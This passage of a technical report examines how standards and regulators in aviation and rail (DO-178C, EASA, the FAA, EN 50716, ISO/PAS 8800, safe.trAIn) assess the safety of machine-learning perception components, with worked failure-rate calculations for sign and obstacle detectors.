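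Dmitriev and colleagues nevertheless show that a learned component can meet all the applicable objectives at Level D, the lowest level for software whose failure has any effect on safety, if the model stops learning before it enters service. Their result depends on how little Level D requires. Only nine of the 43 verification objectives in DO-178C apply at this level, and none of the nine concerns detailed requirements, so a team doesn't have to trace the model's parameters to anything.

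Compliance also depends on how the team classifies the network's learned parameters. DO-178C has a category for data files that change a program's behaviour, such as configuration tables, and the parameters would seem to belong there. The team would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network. They avoid this problem by treating the parameters as part of the design. This may well be legitimate, but the model is equally hard to verify either way. Their paper shows that a team can comply at Level D, but compliance at that level provides little evidence about what the model has learned.

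For railways, Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small parts called micro operational design domains. One part might be a person standing beside a straight track in light rain at dusk. The team writes a requirement for each part, checks that the training data represent it, and tests the model on it. This restores some traceability and gives reviewers something specific to verify. It would also make a group such as construction workers harder to overlook, provided someone thinks to include them. The method does not help with structural coverage. Thomas and Conrad expect these measures, together with checks on the data, to bring a learned component to about basic integrity and possibly to an initial safety integrity level.

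### What the standards say about AI

IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence (AI) only briefly. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post, reports that part 3 of the 2010 edition does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The entry, in a table of techniques for software architecture, reads "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it was meant for a narrower use than finding people in images. A developer can still use a technique that is "not recommended" after recording the reasons and agreeing them with the assessor. Some other functional safety standards do forbid AI, according to the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a draft amendment to the railway software standard EN 50716 that would add guidance on AI for uses that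 are not safety-critical.

Of the newer documents from standards bodies, UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is the closest to a standard for safety cases themselves. It covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Developers decide how to argue about each required topic. An assessor can use the standard to check that a case is thorough, but according to its preface, conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

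ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes safety-related properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It applies mainly to machine learning. Its subject is closer to perception than UL 4600's, because it covers outputs that are wrong or inadequate even when nothing has broken. A railway could borrow from it but could not claim compliance for a train, because it applies to road vehicles.

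ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety across industries and contains information, not requirements. It offers an example of a scheme that sorts AI by how engineers use it and by how far existing standards can deal with it. The usage levels run from A to D:

- Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system. A detector that can trigger the brakes is at A1, while a diagnostic function that makes no automated decisions is at A2.
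- Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing such a system, for example to generate test cases.
- Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often a plant's shutdown system has to act.
- Level D covers AI that is isolated from the safety function, such as a camera that counts passengers.

The report also defines three technology classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently. The software library that carries out a network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. Of these two, the report offers a route to acceptance only for Class II. To place a detector in Class II, its developers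 have to show that suitable methods exist, and experts disagree about whether they do. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the report, calls it an open question how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical applications.

The planned TS 22440 series is meant to turn this material into requirements. According to BSI, existing cross-industry standards do not cover safety-critical AI comprehensively, which makes the technology hard for companies to adopt. Part 1, described in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, contains the requirements and is intended for use with existing functional safety standards. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will provide examples. The series could eventually become the code of practice that railways lack, but only if the rail industry accepts it.

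| Document | Type | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Standard | Third edition published in March 2023 and still the most recent in June 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification | Published in December 2024. ISO plans to revise it and has registered projects for the first two parts of an ISO 8800 series |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Technical specification | In draft. The comment period on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 |

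### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Trains and aircraft come under the Act only indirectly, because the rail interoperability directive and the civil aviation regulation keep their own approval systems. The Act amends both laws so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules under them on AI used as a safety component. Railway suppliers and aircraft manufacturers will therefore encounter these requirements mainly through the rules for their own sectors.

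The EU postponed the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems in 2026, and the Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in listed areas of use and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For trains and aircraft, the August 2028 date matters less than it may seem, because the detailed requirements depend on what the Commission writes into the sector rules and when.

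### Should the safety case replace the tables?

In a proposal from ExamAI, a German research project on testing and auditing AI, Adler and Klaes argue that standards bodies should not fill these gaps with new tables of AI methods for each integrity level. They reason that a new table for SIL 2 should be as effective for AI as the old one is for conventional software, but nobody has established how effective the old one is. They propose that developers instead choose their methods individually and argue that these are sufficient in an assurance case, which is like a safety case but can address any property.

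In their scheme, the developer first shows that conventional software could not reasonably do the job. The developer then limits the harm that the model's errors can cause, for example by checking its outputs for plausibility. Finally, the developer has to show that each model's dangerous errors are both as rare as is reasonably practicable and rarer than a fixed target. Suppose the best available detector misses one person in 200 and any improvement would be grossly expensive. Its developers have done what is reasonably practicable, but the detector is still unacceptable if the target is one in 1,000.

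An explicit argument also reveals assumptions that a table of methods can hide. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. The camera works only if it can detect that heat through their clothes, so the operator may have to restrict what people wear on site.

There are good reasons to keep compliance as the basis of the safety case. In Europe, regulators presume that a machine built to a harmonised standard meets the corresponding legal requirements, which gives manufacturers some certainty. A checklist also takes less reasoning than an original argument, so it can be faster and cheaper, as Adler and Klaes acknowledge. Most of a system with a learned component is still conventional. The brakes, the computer and the software that connects them can follow existing standards, however the model is assessed.

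The ExamAI team discussed its proposal at a workshop with people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. The most serious problem raised there was that two auditors might reach different decisions on the same case, because there are no objective criteria for accepting one. Adler and Klaes mention techniques for calculating confidence in an argument, but cite a review that found no plausible justification for relying on any of them to decide whether to deploy a critical system. Companies may also be unwilling to reveal their designs to one another, and few people know both safety engineering and data science well.

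The two positions overlap. Adler and Klaes would use the documents that existing standards require as evidence in a safety case, and they call for new standards on how to write and audit safety cases. They aim their proposal mainly at industrial machinery, where safety cases are rare. Railways already require a safety case for signalling equipment, so there the proposal would change the argument inside the document more than the approval process around it. In aviation, an alternative called Overarching Properties would similarly replace many detailed objectives with an argument that a system meets three broad ones.

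A safety case is most defensible when it relies on compliance for the hardware, conventional code and record-keeping, and on measured behaviour for the claim that the detector finds people. An auditor can then use existing standards for much of the system, but still has to judge whether the detector's target is strict enough and whether the tests show that the model meets it. A target such as safe.trAIn's 1 per cent makes that judgement easier to check, although someone still has to justify the figure.

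## How do aviation authorities assess a learned component?

Aviation has an established way to justify a limit such as safe.trAIn's 1 per cent. A manufacturer first works out how badly each failure could harm the aircraft. That severity determines how rarely the failure may occur and how rigorously engineers must develop the equipment involved. The industry created this method for hardware that wears out and software that people write. A learned component resembles both in some ways, and authorities in Europe and the United States are still deciding how to treat it.

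### From aircraft hazard to assurance level

The guideline ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft systems, and ARP4761 covers the safety assessment that goes with it. The manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment. For each aircraft function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, and classify the worst credible effect. A failed cabin reading light has no effect on safety, but pilots flying in cloud can lose control if every display that shows whether the wings are level fails.

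Each class of effect has a maximum average rate and a development assurance level. The rates below apply to large aeroplanes. The last column gives the number of DO-178C objectives that apply at each level.

| Worst credible effect | Maximum rate per flight hour | Assurance level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
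| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None set | E | 0 |

European certification guidance derives the one-in-a-billion limit from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to occur about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so all system failures together may cause at most one such accident per ten million flight hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and allotted each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight hours.

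Demonstrating this rate by flying would take too long, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers instead draw a fault tree, a diagram of the smaller failures that can combine to cause the hazard, and give each one a share of the permitted rate. They then use known failure rates to check that the hardware stays within its share.

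Software gets no share of an aircraft system's allowed failure probability, much as under IEC 61508. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous process to find and correct errors.

This omission is hard to defend for a learned component, because the finished model will make errors even if its developers carry out every step correctly, and they can count those errors. Pai expects authorities to require both an assurance level for the development work and a numerical target for the errors.

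Unlike a relay, a model that has stopped learning does not fail at random, because it always gives the same answer to the same image. The randomness comes from what the camera happens to see. Pai defines the failure probability as the share of inputs that the model gets wrong, weighted by how often each input occurs in service. A model that fails only in low sun has a high failure probability at an airport whose taxiways face the sunset and a low one elsewhere, so the figure is meaningful only for a stated operational design domain.

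### Turning a safety target into a detection rate

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, applies these ideas to an aircraft emergency braking system from an earlier case study. While the aircraft taxis, a camera films the ground ahead and a neural network checks the images for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas. When the system confirms a sign, it warns the crew. Pai leaves the automatic braking out of the calculation. Pilots are supposed to look for the signs anyway, so a failure of the warning counts as minor, and the limit is one failure in 1,000 flight hours.

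The fault tree divides this limit among the possible causes, including hardware faults, and allots 4 in 10,000 flights to missed signs. Pai halves this share, assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and the aircraft passes two such signs. The learned component may therefore fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

The next step depends on how many images the network gets. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres in the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and about 20 more while braking. The system looks for signs up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or little more than a second, to confirm one. The design provides 12 images. The component confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

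Suppose the network misses a sign in any one image with probability p, and each miss is independent of the others. The binomial distribution, which also gives the chance of at least seven heads in 12 tosses of a biased coin, then gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 0.1, the result is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. The component reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, so a component that must confirm 99.98 per cent of signs can use a network that finds them in only 90 per cent of images.

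Pai also calculates how many test images the team needs in order to trust the measured miss rate:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured rate and the true one, and δ is the accepted chance that the gap is larger. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ at 0.001. These values require 26,393 images, and halving ε would quadruple that number. The images must also be independent, so 12 frames from one approach to one sign do not count as 12 independent samples.

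The method's weak point is its assumption that misses are independent. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so glare that hides the sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network cannot recognise it in any frame. This adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the miss rate per image, but the component then misses at least 10 signs in 10,000, five times the limit. The formula also gives implausible results for stricter targets. For a network that misses one image in 50, it gives a failure probability below one in a billion, which does not justify accepting the network for a catastrophic hazard.

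Pai acknowledges that the frames are not independent, but replies that the team uses the assumption of independence only to set the requirements. To verify them, the team must test the component on realistic sequences of frames, including against the limit of 2 in 10,000. This is a fair answer if the team runs that test, but the safety claim then rests on the sequence test, and the 90 per cent figure is only a design goal. Even if the component never failed, the team would need about 15,000 separate approaches to signs to be 95 per cent confident that it meets the limit.

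The calculation also omits false alarms, and it assumes that the camera works and that nothing else at the airport looks like a No Entry sign. Pai accepts that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic. A reviewer can still follow every number from the hazard to the test, which isn't possible with the published stop-sign example for AMLAS.

### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, described the evidence it expects in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). The paper has no legal force, but EASA uses it to set conditions for individual projects while it drafts rules.

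EASA first classifies a system by how much authority it has. A later summary by EASA (2026) for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities adds a Level 0 at the bottom. The table gives a hypothetical example of the sign detector at each level.

| Level | Role of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Catalogues signs in recorded video |
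| 1 | Helps a person to perceive or decide, and the person acts | Warns the pilot of a sign |
| 2 | Can decide and act, while a person oversees it and can override it | Applies the brakes, which the pilot can release |
| 3 | Has full authority, with remote monitoring or no person involved | Taxis an aircraft with no pilot on board |

The level of AI is separate from the assurance level, which depends on how much harm a failure could cause. EASA will at first accept a component trained by supervised learning, in which the model learns from labelled examples, only if no part of it needs assurance level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the model finds patterns in unlabelled data, the highest level it will accept is D. These limits exclude a camera system that alone guides an airliner to the runway, because its failure could be catastrophic.

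EASA also forbids developers from lowering the assurance level of parts inside the learned component. In a conventional system, engineers can sometimes develop a part to a lower level if an independent part backs it up.

### What an applicant must show about data and generalisation

Engineers often draw the development of a system as a V. They work down the left side from requirements for the aircraft to requirements for each part, then up the right side, testing the parts and then the aircraft. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. The team defines the requirements, prepares the data, trains a model and verifies it. It then converts the model into software for the aircraft's computer and verifies that software too.

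EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned activities around this process. They are meant to give adequate confidence that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning and that the component performs as required, including on new data and in difficult conditions. Much of this resembles AMLAS, but here an authority decides whether the evidence is good enough.

The applicant starts by defining the operational design domain. For the sign detector, this would include the airports, weather, light, taxiing speeds and camera position. EASA gave developers no further guidance on how to define this domain, so Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), mostly at the German Aerospace Center, developed a method for doing so in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*.

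The applicant must then show that the data suit the domain. The labels must be accurate, and the data must be complete, meaning that they contain every relevant condition, and representative, meaning that each condition appears about as often as it does in service. Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Few aircraft taxi through snow at night, so a representative set of images may contain too few such scenes to train or test a model on them. If the applicant adds more, the average error rate on the set no longer predicts the rate in service unless the applicant corrects for the change.

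Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, summarise EASA's main objectives for the model itself:

- The applicant defines suitable performance measures and tests the model against them on independent data.
- It gives a numerical bound on generalisation, meaning how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it.
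- It shows that the model tolerates noise, small changes to its inputs and abnormal situations.
- It documents how it converted the trained model for the aircraft's computer, and shows that the conversion did not degrade the model's behaviour.
- It keeps records that let an auditor trace each version of the model back to its data and training run.

The bound on generalisation is the hardest of these to provide. Pai's formula for the number of test images gives one such bound, and it works for any model whose errors testers can count. But the bound holds only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images in service. If the team photographed signs only at southern European airports, testing on 26,393 images would reveal little about how the model performs in a Norwegian winter. The bound also applies to the average error rate, so it would not show whether most of the misses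 involve one kind of sign.

EASA acknowledges that current machine learning may be unable to meet some of the agency's objectives. Where developers cannot fully explain how a model works, EASA expects additional measures to reduce the remaining risk. It also managed MLEAP, a two-year research project to find concrete ways for applicants to comply. Airbus Protect (an aircraft safety consultancy), LNE (a French measurement laboratory) and Numalis (a software company) wrote the project's final report, according to EASA.

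### From guidance to European rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU AI Act. The proposal sets out general requirements on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic services. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to Bailey (2025) in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, but had not done so by September.

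On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge). EASA is thus moving towards guidance for aircraft with no person on board, although the first rules for pilot assistance are still unfinished.

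### The draft industry standard

Manufacturers would prefer one set of evidence that satisfies every authority. DO-178C provides this for conventional software because both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognise it. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE, is writing a counterpart for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

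SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, defines its central concept, the machine learning constituent, as one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. Developers and authorities treat the constituent as a single entity for assurance. In Pai's example, it includes the step that counts detections across 12 images. The earlier case study had placed this step in the braking controller, but Pai considers it inseparable from detection. A network that misses a tenth of the images is acceptable only if the constituent includes this step.

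The first issue of the standard covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. It applies only up to level C, so developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment requires level A or B. It does not cover human factors or information security. After training and verifying the model, the team implements the constituent under the existing guidelines, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware.

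The presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A model with a known error rate can still be correct if "correct" means that it meets its performance requirements, which can permit some errors. The safety argument then depends on whether those requirements follow from the hazard, as they do in Pai's calculation.

The standard, ED-324, is late. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE has since moved its target to 31 December 2026 and lists the standard as a draft. It doesn't expect supporting information and worked use cases until June 2027. The delay also affects regulation, because EASA had wanted the standard in time to support its own rules.

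### The FAA's approach

EASA writes general guidance before it approves products, whereas the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's 2024 roadmap keeps existing processes wherever they work and starts with functions of low criticality. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. The FAA will consider only learned AI for initial approvals. It settles new questions through issue papers, in which it and an applicant agree how a particular product can comply.

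In 2025 the FAA had doubts about the draft standard because it focuses more on how developers build a model than on evaluating the finished one. The FAA wanted applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of each model and show that the deployed system meets them. The characteristics include the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Applicants would also have to show that their data cover all valid inputs and consider how the model behaves outside its operational design domain.

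The FAA puts more weight on product evidence than on process evidence. EASA also requires tests on independent data and a bound on generalisation, so a manufacturer could use much of the same test evidence for both authorities. The larger problem for manufacturers is that, without a common standard or a specific agreement, neither authority has to accept the other's judgement of that evidence.

### Overarching Properties

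The Overarching Properties are a more radical alternative. They came out of an initiative that the FAA sponsored, as Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, notes, but the NASA report that presents them is not official guidance. Instead of meeting a long list of objectives, an applicant would argue that the product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete compared with the behaviour people want.
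- **Correctness:** the product does what its definition says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

To establish intent for the sign detector, engineers would have to justify the choice of signs and the distance of 85 metres. They would establish correctness largely through tests across the operational design domain. Innocuity is much harder to establish, because engineers cannot tell which of a network's stored numbers are unnecessary. They would have to argue from the network's behaviour, for example by showing that it does not mistake red vehicles for signs and trigger needless warnings.

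This approach would bring something close to a safety case into civil aircraft certification. The applicant would choose the evidence and explain why it is sufficient, which avoids traceability and code coverage requirements that a learned component cannot usefully meet. But with three broad properties to satisfy, an applicant would have a less clear idea of when the work is finished than under DO-178C. Two assessors could also disagree about the same argument, which was the main objection to the ExamAI proposal.

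### What the authorities have approved

The best-documented case is Collins Aerospace software that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow it. The software uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing, and it has assurance level D. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how the network can comply. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom (Cofer) works for Collins, present the project as proof that existing processes can certify machine learning.

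An issue paper establishes only an accepted method of compliance, and the applicant still has to carry out the method and obtain approval for the equipment. The function is unusually easy to check because engineers can run the original algorithm on as many inputs as they like and compare its answers with the network's. No such algorithm exists for finding a sign in a photograph, so people have to supply the correct answers.

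In Europe, several manufacturers had applied to EASA by 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA's summary of September 2026 lists guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved airborne system. The list may be incomplete, so EASA may have approved a system that it omits. According to the summary, the industry is already exploring AI assistance for aircrew.

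Many of the planned uses depend on perception. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing, detecting other aircraft, and finding obstacles on drone delivery pads. The Collins case is a precedent for documenting a network's data and training, but it helps much less with showing that a camera system will detect what is there.

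## What must be shown for a driverless train's obstacle detection?

Driverless trains have carried passengers for decades, but on tracks that people and large objects can hardly reach. On an open line, the driver watches for a person, a fallen tree or a landslide ahead, and a perception component would have to take over that job. The component's safety case has to state how often it may miss an obstacle. In Pai's aviation example, the severity of the failure determined the equivalent limit. Railway specialists still disagree about theirs, and two of their proposals differ by a factor of about ten or of several thousand, depending on how often a train meets an obstacle.

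### Grades of automation

The international standard IEC 62290-1 divides train operation into five grades of automation (GoA).

| Grade | Who drives | What protects against obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Driver, without automatic protection | Driver |
| GoA 1 | Driver, with a system that can stop the train, for example after it passes a red signal | Driver |
| GoA 2 | The train starts and stops automatically, with a driver in the cab | Driver |
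| GoA 3 | The train drives itself, with an attendant on board | A closed track or a detection system |
| GoA 4 | The train drives itself and needs no staff on board | A closed track or a detection system |

For obstacle detection, the important step is from GoA 2 to GoA 3, because at GoA 3 nobody in the cab is watching the track. At GoA 4, a control centre can still intervene, according to Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute.

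Metros became driverless by closing off the track. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, point out that engineers can neglect unexpected obstacles where there are platform screen doors and secured tracks. A metro's good safety record is therefore evidence for its barriers, doors and signalling, but almost no evidence that a camera would detect a person on the rails, because the metro hardly ever needs one to. Siemens Mobility's final report on the safe.trAIn project, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß), found no product on the market for fully automatic operation on open main lines.

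Experience with cars does not transfer directly either. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, this is because trains have to detect obstacles at different distances and work out whether an object is on their own track. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, a summary by one of the project's assessors, gives the required range as 600 metres. This is about right for a train at 120 km/h, which needs about 590 metres to stop with the braking rate and one-second delay from the earlier train example.

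### What the railway standards require

Three European standards apply to such a system. EN 50126 describes the life cycle of a railway system, from concept through risk analysis, design and acceptance to decommissioning. At each phase, the parties specify or demonstrate reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. EN 50129 covers the safety case for signalling equipment. In the 2018 edition, which safe.trAIn used, the case has six parts: a system definition, a quality management report, a safety management report, a technical report on why the design is safe even when parts fail, references to related safety cases, and a conclusion. EN 50716 covers software and, like IEC 61508, has tables of techniques with a recommendation for each integrity level.

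In *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, a project report for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, Röhrig (2025) concludes that EN 50126 and EN 50129 apply unchanged to the train as a whole, even if some of its components use machine learning. This makes sense because the duty to identify hazards and show that the train controls them does not depend on the technology.

The difficulty is that EN 50716 lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" for SIL 1 to SIL 4, and makes no recommendation on them for basic integrity. An annex explains that machine learning is still developing and has no generally accepted verification method. The draft amendment mentioned earlier would not change the "not recommended" rating for safety-critical uses.

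A developer can still depart from the recommendation if they justify doing so for the particular application. Röhrig warns that the justification must cover more than one line of a table, because a learned component also fails to meet many other requirements on development activities and documents. Developers can borrow measures from ISO/IEC TR 5469, ISO/PAS 8800 or a German guideline on autonomous systems, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, but they must show that each measure is effective enough for the integrity level in question. The safe.trAIn partners reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources. Meller and colleagues report that there was too little experience with most of them to recommend how to apply them at a given level.

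### How often may the detector miss an obstacle?

Gleirscher and colleagues use a tolerable hazard rate of one per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), the upper limit for SIL 3. The hazard is a false negative, meaning that the system fails to detect an obstacle that is present. At this rate, one train running day and night would miss an obstacle about once in 1,140 years. The rate comes from an earlier analysis and applies here to freight trains at up to 120 km/h. They justify it on the grounds that a freight train collision endangers few people, and they expect that future railway standards will not be stricter.

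This reasoning works when a freight train runs into a landslide, since few people are on board, but not when a train hits a person on the track, who will probably die whatever the train is carrying.

The safe.trAIn project instead chose a probability of failure on demand of 1 per cent. Meller and colleagues explain that regional trains meet dangerous obstacles very rarely, apparently less than once a year. Safety experts then derived the 1 per cent using event trees, which are diagrams that start from an event, such as an obstacle on the track, and branch into what could happen next. The report doesn't give the frequencies in the trees, so a reader cannot check the result.

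An hourly rate and a probability on demand are comparable only if the number of demands is known:

missed obstacles per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure on demand

If a train meets two dangerous obstacles a day and misses 1 per cent of them, it misses 2/24 × 0.01, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴, obstacles per hour, which is one every 50 days. The table shows how this rate changes with the number of obstacles, counting every hour of the year.

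| Dangerous obstacles per train | Missed per hour at 1 per cent | Compared with 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two a day | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | About 8,300 times as high |
| One a month | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | About 140 times as high |
| One a year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | About 11 times as high |
| One in 11.4 years | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Equal |

Two dangerous obstacles per train per day is only an assumption, and far more than safe.trAIn expects. If each train met one a year, a fleet of 1,000 would miss about ten annually, compared with about one under the hourly limit, which is still a large difference but not an absurd one.

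The safety case must therefore define what qualifies as a demand and count how many occur. If people often cross the tracks near a station and nearly all of them step aside in time, the railway could count every crossing or only those in which the train must brake. This choice greatly affects the result. It can also make the 1 per cent target unsuitable, because IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand only for functions needed no more than once a year. For functions needed more often, it uses an hourly failure rate.

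Meller and colleagues equate 1 per cent with SIL 2 and cite an earlier German study, ATO-Risk, as confirmation. Gleirscher and colleagues report that the strictest level the same study recommends is SIL 3, and that it describes conditions in which a lower level might be acceptable. The two readings are compatible if a regional train meets those conditions, but its safety case would have to show that it does.

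The SIL 2 label also makes a 1 per cent failure rate sound stricter than it is. The on-demand range for SIL 2 runs from one failure in 1,000 to one in 100, so 1 per cent is at its weakest end. EN 50716 has no accepted methods for machine learning at SIL 2 either. Thomas and Conrad look to the design of the whole system to make up for what the learned component cannot achieve alone, for example by adding a second detector that works differently.

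Finally, the project calculates the probability of failure as 1 minus recall, where recall is the share of real obstacles that the system detects. If the system detects 990 of 1,000 obstacles, its recall is 99 per cent and its probability of failure is 1 per cent. The calculation works only if testers count encounters with obstacles, not single images.

### The human driver as a yardstick

A railway could avoid some of this argument by showing that its detector is at least as good as a driver. The rule that drivers follow is of little help because it contains no numbers. Deutsche Bahn requires them to watch the line, signals, level crossings and overhead wires for irregularities that could endanger the train, and drivers use common sense to interpret this. The safe.trAIn engineers had to specify the object size, distance, lighting and surface reflectivity at which the system must detect an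 object. They left the operator to list which objects the train must brake for and which it may ignore.

Meller and colleagues take the driver's error probability as 1 per cent, from a 1993 thesis by Hinzen on human error and railway safety. This equals the detector's target, but a general figure for human error may not describe how reliably a driver notices a person several hundred metres away at night.

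The other common figure, one driver error per 1,000 hours, matches a 1 per cent chance of error per opportunity only if an opportunity arises about every ten hours. Drivers meet signals and speed limits far more often than that, and dangerous obstacles far less often, so a safety case for obstacle detection cannot simply substitute one figure for the other.

Thomas and Conrad cite a study in which drivers could avoid only about 30 per cent of collisions even in good visibility. This suggests that a detector's range may matter more than its miss rate. Suppose 100 obstacles lie in the path of trains and a fully attentive driver could stop for 30 of them. A detector with the same range that missed 1 per cent of those 30 would add 0.3 collisions to the 70 that happen anyway. Reducing the miss rate to 0.1 per cent would prevent 0.27 collisions, while detecting obstacles from further away might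 prevent many more.

This is a good argument against requiring an extremely low miss rate, but a weak one for accepting the driver's performance as sufficient. Under the ALARP test, a British railway would have to consider an affordable detector with a longer range, however poorly drivers perform.

Better data on drivers may settle part of the question. The German project ATO-Sense used simulators to measure how quickly and reliably drivers notice obstacles, and how attention and fatigue affect their performance. But drivers in a simulator may expect something to happen, so the results could overstate how well they detect obstacles. A German working group has also been preparing a specification on human performance, DIN SPEC 91516, as a basis for requirements on automated trains.

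### The safe.trAIn safety case

The publicly funded safe.trAIn project ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Its 16 partners included Siemens, Fraunhofer, two universities, standards bodies and three inspection companies. They set out to develop a method and a prototype, not a complete safety case for a train in service. The prototype was meant to detect people on the track and objects large enough to endanger the train and its passengers.

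One learned component finds the track in the camera image, and others find people or large objects. The system then divides the area ahead into three zones. It reacts immediately to an object in the danger zone, which covers the space the train will pass through and the area close to it. It prepares to react to an object in the warning zone and only monitors objects in the outer observation zone. If the track detector detects a curve incorrectly, the system can place a person in the wrong zone and fail to brake, even though the person detector worked perfectly.

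The safety argument has five parts, which Meller and colleagues call pillars and expect to make up for one another's weaknesses:

- a development process suited to perception;
- redundancy between different sensors and detection methods;
- an understanding of why the system reaches its decisions;
- tests with real and synthetic data;
- monitoring in service.

The partners kept the structure of EN 50129 for the system as a whole and added material on machine learning. Fraunhofer IKS led the work on the arguments for individual learned components. These arguments are drawn in Goal Structuring Notation and start from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns". *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) defines these as underlying issues specific to AI that may harm a system's safety. The argument is that a component is acceptably safe if its developers have dealt sufficiently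 with every concern on the list.

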